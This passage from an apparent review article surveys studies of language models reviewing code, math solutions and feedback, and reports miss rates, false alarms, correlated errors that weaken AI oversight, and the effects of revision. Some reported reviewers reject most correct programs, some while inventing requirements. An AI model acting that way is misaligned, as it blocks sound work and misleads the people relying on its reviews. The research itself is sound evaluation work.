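|---|---|---|
| Faulty attempts accepted | 68% to 82% | 37% to 52% |
| Correct attempts rejected | 14% to 34% | 45% to 61% |

When a different model did the review, the miss rate fell, but the false alarm rate rose by about as much. The reviewers were stricter with other models' code without being much better at telling good code from bad, so the first row alone overstates the benefit of switching models. A user could get the same result by asking the original model to be more suspicious.

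Claude Opus 5.5 also missed more errors in its own code, accepting 91% of its own faulty attempts and 75% of the others'. It was the best of the ten at telling faulty attempts from correct ones, but across all authors it rejected only 23% of the faulty attempts and 8% of the correct ones. These errors were hard to find partly because each agent had submitted the faulty code as finished. For errors like these, a second model that reads the code and writes its own tests seems to add little.

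A second reviewer can make the work worse if it is allowed to rewrite it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 medium or hard programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's without running them, and returned a final version of each.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
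|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | | |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude left ten problems unsolved. As reviewers, Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed three of them, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 programs that had worked. In one case it replaced a correct method for finding a median with one that failed.

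Reviewing GPT-5.5's programs helped more, although most of the gain didn't need a second model. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, and Claude fixed 26. With Claude's reviews, GPT-5.5's programs did only about as well as the ones Claude wrote itself. Xiang and colleagues point out that a weaker model gains more from a stronger reviewer than a stronger model gains from a weaker one, so their results can't show whether it matters for any other reason which model writes and which reviews.

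The prompt probably contributed to the damage, because it required a complete program even when the reviewer had nothing to correct. It's safer to have the second model list errors, each with an input that triggers it, and to change the program only after someone confirms them.

### Shared errors in stronger models

The most obvious second reviewer is another leading model. Two papers from 2025 found that better models tend to make more similar mistakes, which limits how many of the first model's missed errors the second can catch.

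*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

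Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. But more accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after the researchers took these factors into account. Some pairs were similar for no visible reason, such as a model from Google and one from the company Writer. They chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A user who picked these two as independent reviewers would have got almost nothing from the second.

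Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Their measure of similarity corrects for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend.

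When nine models marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones, they also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even at equal accuracy. A judge is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

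Two strong reviewers can still miss fewer errors than two weak ones, even when the strong reviewers' misses are more correlated. Two reviewers that each miss 40% of errors, with a correlation of 0.26 between their misses, both miss the same 22%, while two that each miss 20%, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. The two papers also measured multiple-choice answers rather than missed errors, and the models they tested are at least a year older than current ones.

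### Panels of three or more models

When a second reviewer adds less than expected, a third usually adds even less. In Song's first run, adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude and GPT-5.4 raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%, or two more errors out of 150.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for a panel that decides by majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

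effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For nine judges, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, but people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

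A review that acts on any flag works differently from a vote, because one good reviewer is enough to catch an error. What limits it is the share of errors that every reviewer misses, and correlations between pairs can't reveal that share once there are three or more reviewers. Take four errors, and three reviewers that each miss two:

| | Reviewer A misses | Reviewer B misses | Reviewer C misses | Missed by all |
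|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | Error 1 |
| Second case | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | None |

In both cases, any two reviewers share exactly one miss, and their misses have zero correlation. But the panel misses a quarter of the errors in the first case and none in the second.

Chen proved this in general and found that real models resemble the first case more than the correlations suggest. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of math problems, about two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. That figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. Similarly, every system missed the same seven omissions in Litvak's psychology papers, and another model would probably have missed them too.

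### Choosing a second reviewer

The surest way to choose a second reviewer is to test each candidate on errors the team already knows about. The team runs the current reviewer and each candidate on the same test set with the same prompt, then counts how many errors each candidate misses and how many of those the current reviewer also misses. The team should also run the current reviewer a second time to see how much of the gain comes from just having another review.

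Suppose the current reviewer misses 40 of 100 errors, and the other reviews turn out like this:

| Second review | Misses alone | Missed by both | New errors found | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reviewer again | 40 | 32 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Model A | 35 | 27 | 13 | 0.56 |
| Model B | 45 | 24 | 16 | 0.25 |

Model A is the better reviewer on its own, but Model B finds more of what the current reviewer misses. The difference between them is only three errors, which could easily be chance, and the team would need several hundred errors to be confident about a gap that small. The team should compare both models with the cheaper option of running the current reviewer again. If Model A does better alone, the team should also try two reviews by Model A, since Song's results suggest that replacing the first reviewer may work about as well as adding a second.

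The test set should include work by the model whose output the team will review, with mistakes that model really made. Cuadron and Gupta's GPT reviewers were much stricter with other models' code than with their own, so a test on another model's work could give the wrong miss rate for both reviewers. The test set also needs error-free work, because a team that acts on flags from either reviewer has to deal with false alarms from both.

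The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's findings until it has finished its own review. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, later reviewers could read earlier reviewers' conclusions and only confirmed them. The team can compare the two lists afterwards. An error that only one reviewer reports still needs checking, because the other reviewer's failure to report it is weak evidence that the work is sound.

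## Weighing missed errors against false alarms

Whether it is worth accepting more false alarms to miss fewer errors depends on what happens to the work after the review.

Some reviewers get a low miss rate by rejecting nearly everything. When Jin and Chen asked Llama 3.1 8B to explain its verdicts on the MBPP exercises, it accepted only 2 of the 533 buggy programs, a miss rate of 0.4%, but it also rejected 490 of the 533 correct ones. A programmer who relied on it would have had to recheck nearly all of the correct code.

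### Over-acceptance and over-rejection

A reviewer over-accepts when it passes much of the flawed work, and over-rejects when it flags much of the sound work. Researchers have found strong cases of both.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback, a miss rate above 75%. A model with exactly those rates would be right on about 91% of the items, slightly less than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything unread.

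Jin and Chen's reviewers mostly made the opposite mistake:

| | Jain and colleagues | Jin and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Work under review | Feedback on students' programs | Short programs |
| Share that was flawed | About 7.5% | Half |
| Flawed work accepted | Over 75% for most models | 8% to 12% on average |
| Sound work rejected | Under 4% for most models | 42% to 61% on average |

GPT-4o was a reviewer in both studies, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The prompts probably explain some of it. Jain and colleagues' prompt attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, included the assistant's corrected program, and gave a worked example in which the feedback was valid. It also warned that feedback might be invalid, but most of the context favoured acceptance. Jin and Chen's longest prompt told the model it was a senior engineer who specializes in code review,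 and asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no.

The tasks also differ in how easily a reviewer can find a reason to reject. A correct program has to work for every allowed input, so one imagined problem is enough to reject it. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. In 48%, the model claimed a logic error, often without an example showing it, and in 14% it invented a requirement. By contrast, Jain and colleagues' "valid" category was broad and included style suggestions and plain descriptions of the code.

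The source of the errors may matter too. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models both write and review answers, and found that stronger models made errors that were harder to catch. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), the catch rate in that study fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. The invalid feedback came from capable models that had presumably tried to get it right, whereas most of Jin and Chen's bugs were planted. Zhou and colleagues also found that reviewers reject more correct answers on hard problems, but that can't explain much here, since MBPP exercises are easy. Neither study changed these features one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

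### False alarms that were correct

Newer models reject correct code much less often. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six current models, using the same programs and scoring. The models rejected 14.9% of the programs labelled correct under the shortest prompt and 20.3% under the longest, about a third of the original rates.

Many of those rejections were justified. The study examined 135 programs labeled correct that at least one reviewer had rejected under the longest prompt, and 77 of them were defective. With corrected labels, the false alarm rate was 3.7% for the shortest prompt and 5.9% for the longest, while the miss rate was about 1% for both. However, the study looked for defects mainly in programs that reviewers had rejected. A defective program that every reviewer accepted would still count as correct, so the true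 miss rate could be higher.

Current models can err in either direction. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), Mahmud's test on chip designs, twelve models rejected correct modules 5.5 times as often as they missed bugs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that misses were more common on 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter ones. Claude Opus 5.5 at its default effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones, although it could run the code. Some of these misses may have been reasonable verdicts, because for 32 of the wrong changes the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

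Missed errors and false alarms call for different remedies. Jain and colleagues reduced missed errors by rejecting feedback if at least four of their 14 models objected to it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jin and Chen reduced false alarms by running the reviewer's proposed fix alongside the original program. They overturned the rejection if both passed the tests and gave the same outputs, or if only the fix failed. This cut the average false alarm rate on MBPP from 69.0% to 28.9%, but misses rose slightly for most models.

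### Tanveer's experiment with three reviewers

These tests measure only the reviewer's verdict, while *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) also measured how the verdict affected the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, solved 100 olympiad math problems and got 52 right. Three models separately reviewed all 100 solutions: the solver itself, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, the solver read the criticism and revised its answer once. All the answers were numbers, so a program could grade them.

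| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 52% |
| The solver itself | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 (0%) | 52% |

The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was significant (p = 0.0005), but the 6-point gain with self-review was not (p = 0.146). The difference between the two final accuracies wasn't significant either (p = 0.238), so the experiment doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b helped more than self-review. Llama changed none of the answers but roughly doubled the number of tokens.

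Self-review was strict here, perhaps because the reviewer saw only the problem and the solution, which leaves little room for self-attribution bias. It may also have been strict because Tanveer showed all the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which could make a sound argument look unsupported. This could also hide an early mistake. Tanveer shortened the solutions because the provider's usage limit had cut off many of gpt-oss-20b's reviews in a trial run.

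Even with the shorter input, 16 of gpt-oss-20b's 100 reviews were unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this can only have lowered the model's catch rate. The same is true of its false alarm rate, which might have been higher than 2% if all the reviews had been readable.

### Repair, damage and ignored criticism

After a rejection, the solver may repair a wrong answer or damage a right one. It may also replace one wrong answer with another, or ignore the criticism and give the same answer again. Tanveer counted each result:

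| After the rejection | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right (repair) | 9 | 12 |
| Right answer became wrong (damage) | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 | 3 |
| Right answer stayed the same | 15 | 1 |
| Total rejections | 59 | 28 |

The final score is the original 52 plus the repairs minus the damage, which gives 58 for self-review and 64 for gpt-oss-20b.

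Self-review did little damage only because the solver ignored most of its bad advice. Of the 18 right answers that self-review rejected, the solver kept 15 and changed 3 to wrong answers. In one case, the reviewer brought in an irrelevant theorem about circles, and the solver changed its correct answer of 17 to 7. If the solver had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its final score would have been 43, well below its score without review. A low damage rate is therefore weak evidence of a good reviewer unless the solver usually follows the criticism.

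A solver can also ignore good criticism. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organizing a team of models on 4,181 olympiad problems. In one, a separate reviewer sent comments to the solver. In the other, three models discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The separate reviewer was more precise: 86.1% of its warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64.4% in the group. But useful criticism from the separate reviewer changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% in the group. The group also solved more problems (89.2% against 85.2%). The two setups differ in many ways, and the group used about 50% more tokens, so the handling of criticism may not explain the whole gap. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each comment lowered its accuracy, while putting the comments directly into the text it was working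 from helped somewhat.

When a model does change its answer, the new one is often wrong. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong, across several models and question sets. In Tanveer's data, the figures are 26 of 35 (74%) for self-review and 12 of 24 (50%) for gpt-oss-20b. Most of these answers were already wrong before the change, so these rates overstate the harm. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition problems in one of Nilayam and colleagues' tests, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

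Repair is much easier on some tasks. In the repeat of Jin and Chen's experiment, 93.1% of the proposed fixes for buggy programs passed the tests. When the reviewers rejected a program labelled correct, 17.5% of their fixes failed the tests or didn't run.

A second check after revision can also miss errors. In *DATUM* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, models rechecked repaired versions of work they had rejected. The models approved dozens of cases that were still wrong, which almost cancelled the gain from the repairs.

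### The chance that passed work is flawed

Someone who receives a clean review wants to know how likely it is that the work still contains an error. This depends on the miss rate m, the false alarm rate f and the share of work that was flawed before the review, q. The reviewer passes the flawed work that it misses, which is q·m of the total, and the sound work that it leaves alone, which is (1 − q)(1 − f). Therefore:

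chance that passed work is flawed = q·m / (q·m + (1 − q)(1 − f))

In Tanveer's experiment, 48% of the answers were wrong at the start. Self-review passed 41 answers, of which 7, or 17%, were wrong. The formula gives the same result, 0.07/(0.07 + 0.34). The other reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, passed 72 answers, of which 21, or 29%, were wrong. Because there were so few answers, the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, running from about 9% to 31% for self-review and from about 20% to 41% for gpt-oss-20b.

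The 72 also include the 16 answers with unreadable reviews. If those were wrong as often as the whole set, about 8 of the 21 misses would be among them. That would leave about 13 wrong answers among the 56 that gpt-oss-20b passed in a readable review, or 23%.

Unlike the miss rate, this measure doesn't improve when a reviewer rejects more work at random, because random rejection removes the same proportion of flawed and sound work. A reviewer can still do well on it by passing very little. In the opening example, Llama 3.1 8B passed only 45 of the 1,066 MBPP programs, and 2 of those (4%) were buggy. Evaluators therefore also need to report the share of work that passes.

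The formula is simpler in odds. A clean review multiplies the odds that the work is flawed by m/(1 − f). For self-review this is about 0.22, and for gpt-oss-20b about 0.45. The table applies the same calculation to other starting shares, using a miss rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 4% for Jain and colleagues' reviewers:

| Reviewer | Odds multiplied by | 50% flawed at the start | 20% flawed | 5% flawed |
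|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanveer's self-review | 0.22 | 18% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Tanveer's gpt-oss-20b | 0.45 | 31% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Shen and colleagues' Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 33% | 11% | 2.6% |
| Jain and colleagues' typical model | 0.78 | 44% | 16% | 3.9% |

When a reviewer like Jain and colleagues' finds no error, that is very weak evidence that the feedback is valid. With the actual 7.5% share of invalid feedback, it would lower the chance of an error only from 7.5% to about 6%.

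The table assumes that a reviewer's rates don't change with the share of flawed work, but they may. Work with few errors often comes from a strong author, and Zhou and colleagues found that a strong author's errors are harder to catch. The right-hand column is therefore probably too optimistic.

A second clean review from the same reviewer may add almost nothing. When Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat 20 of its reviews at high effort, none of the verdicts changed.

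The formula also needs q, which a team seldom knows. A team that has measured its reviewer's miss and false alarm rates can estimate q from the share of work that the reviewer flags, F:

q = (F − f) / (1 − m − f)

With gpt-oss-20b's unrounded rates, this gives 0.26/0.54, or 48%. But if the reviewer flags flawed and sound work almost equally often, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is unreliable. For Jain and colleagues' typical model, the denominator is 0.21, and overstating the false alarm rate by one percentage point would lower the estimate from 7.5% to about 3%. They got better results by fitting the rates of all 14 models together. With human labels for the feedback from five authors, their largest error for a sixth author was 1.2 percentage points.

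### Why the better filter helped revision less

Self-review passed fewer wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b did, but it rejected more answers overall. If an expert who makes no mistakes had redone every answer self-review rejected, the expert would have redone 59 answers and 7 errors would have remained, for a final accuracy of 93%. With gpt-oss-20b, the expert would have redone only 28 answers, but 21 errors would have remained, for an accuracy of 79%.

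In the experiment, rejected answers went back to the solver that had produced them, so catching an error helped only if the criticism led the solver to the right answer. The solver corrected 9 of the 41 wrong answers that self-review rejected (22%) and 12 of the 27 that gpt-oss-20b rejected (44%). The difference just falls short of significance (p = 0.06) on the kind of test Tanveer uses for such comparisons.

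The difference is probably because gpt-oss-20b gave more useful criticism. A solver that lacks the idea needed for a problem will probably lack it as a reviewer too, even if it can tell that something is wrong. The main explanation isn't that gpt-oss-20b found different errors. Self-review passed only 7 wrong answers, so it must have rejected at least 20 of the 27 that gpt-oss-20b rejected, and at least 5 of the 12 repairs were to answers that both had rejected.

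Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability affects which answers it rejects much more clearly than it affects how well the solver repairs them. The data strongly support the effect on rejections but are too limited to rule out that repairs also depend on the reviewer. The reviewers also came from different model families, so the experiment can't separate the effect of capability from that of model family.

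Self-review was the better filter because it had a low threshold for flagging errors. It was worse than gpt-oss-20b at telling errors from correct work, with a d' of about 1.5 against 2.2, so gpt-oss-20b might have been the better filter if its threshold had been lower.

### Choosing a measure for each use

The right measure depends on what happens after the review:

| Use of the review | What to measure |
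|---|---|
| Releasing passed work without another check | Chance that passed work is flawed, and the share that passes |
| Having a person check every flag | Precision, the number of flags and the errors left over |
| Having a model revise flagged work | Repairs minus damage, or final accuracy |
| Comparing prompts or settings | Miss rate and false alarm rate on the same test set |

Shen and colleagues' results show why comparing settings requires both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Raising the effort from low to medium cut Claude Opus 5.5's miss rate from 67% to 47%, and it still rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes, so the extra effort made it a better reviewer. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the same step cut the miss rate from 78% to 64% but raised the false alarm rate from 6% to 20%, so on balance it was no better at telling wrong changes from correct ones.

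When a person handles the flags, a team can compare reviewers by weighing missed errors against false alarms. In Tanveer's data, self-review missed 14 fewer errors than gpt-oss-20b but raised 17 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed error is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and the rates had stayed the same, self-review would have missed about 15 fewer errors per 1,000 answers but raised about 311 more false alarms. It would then be the better choice only if a missed error were more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm.
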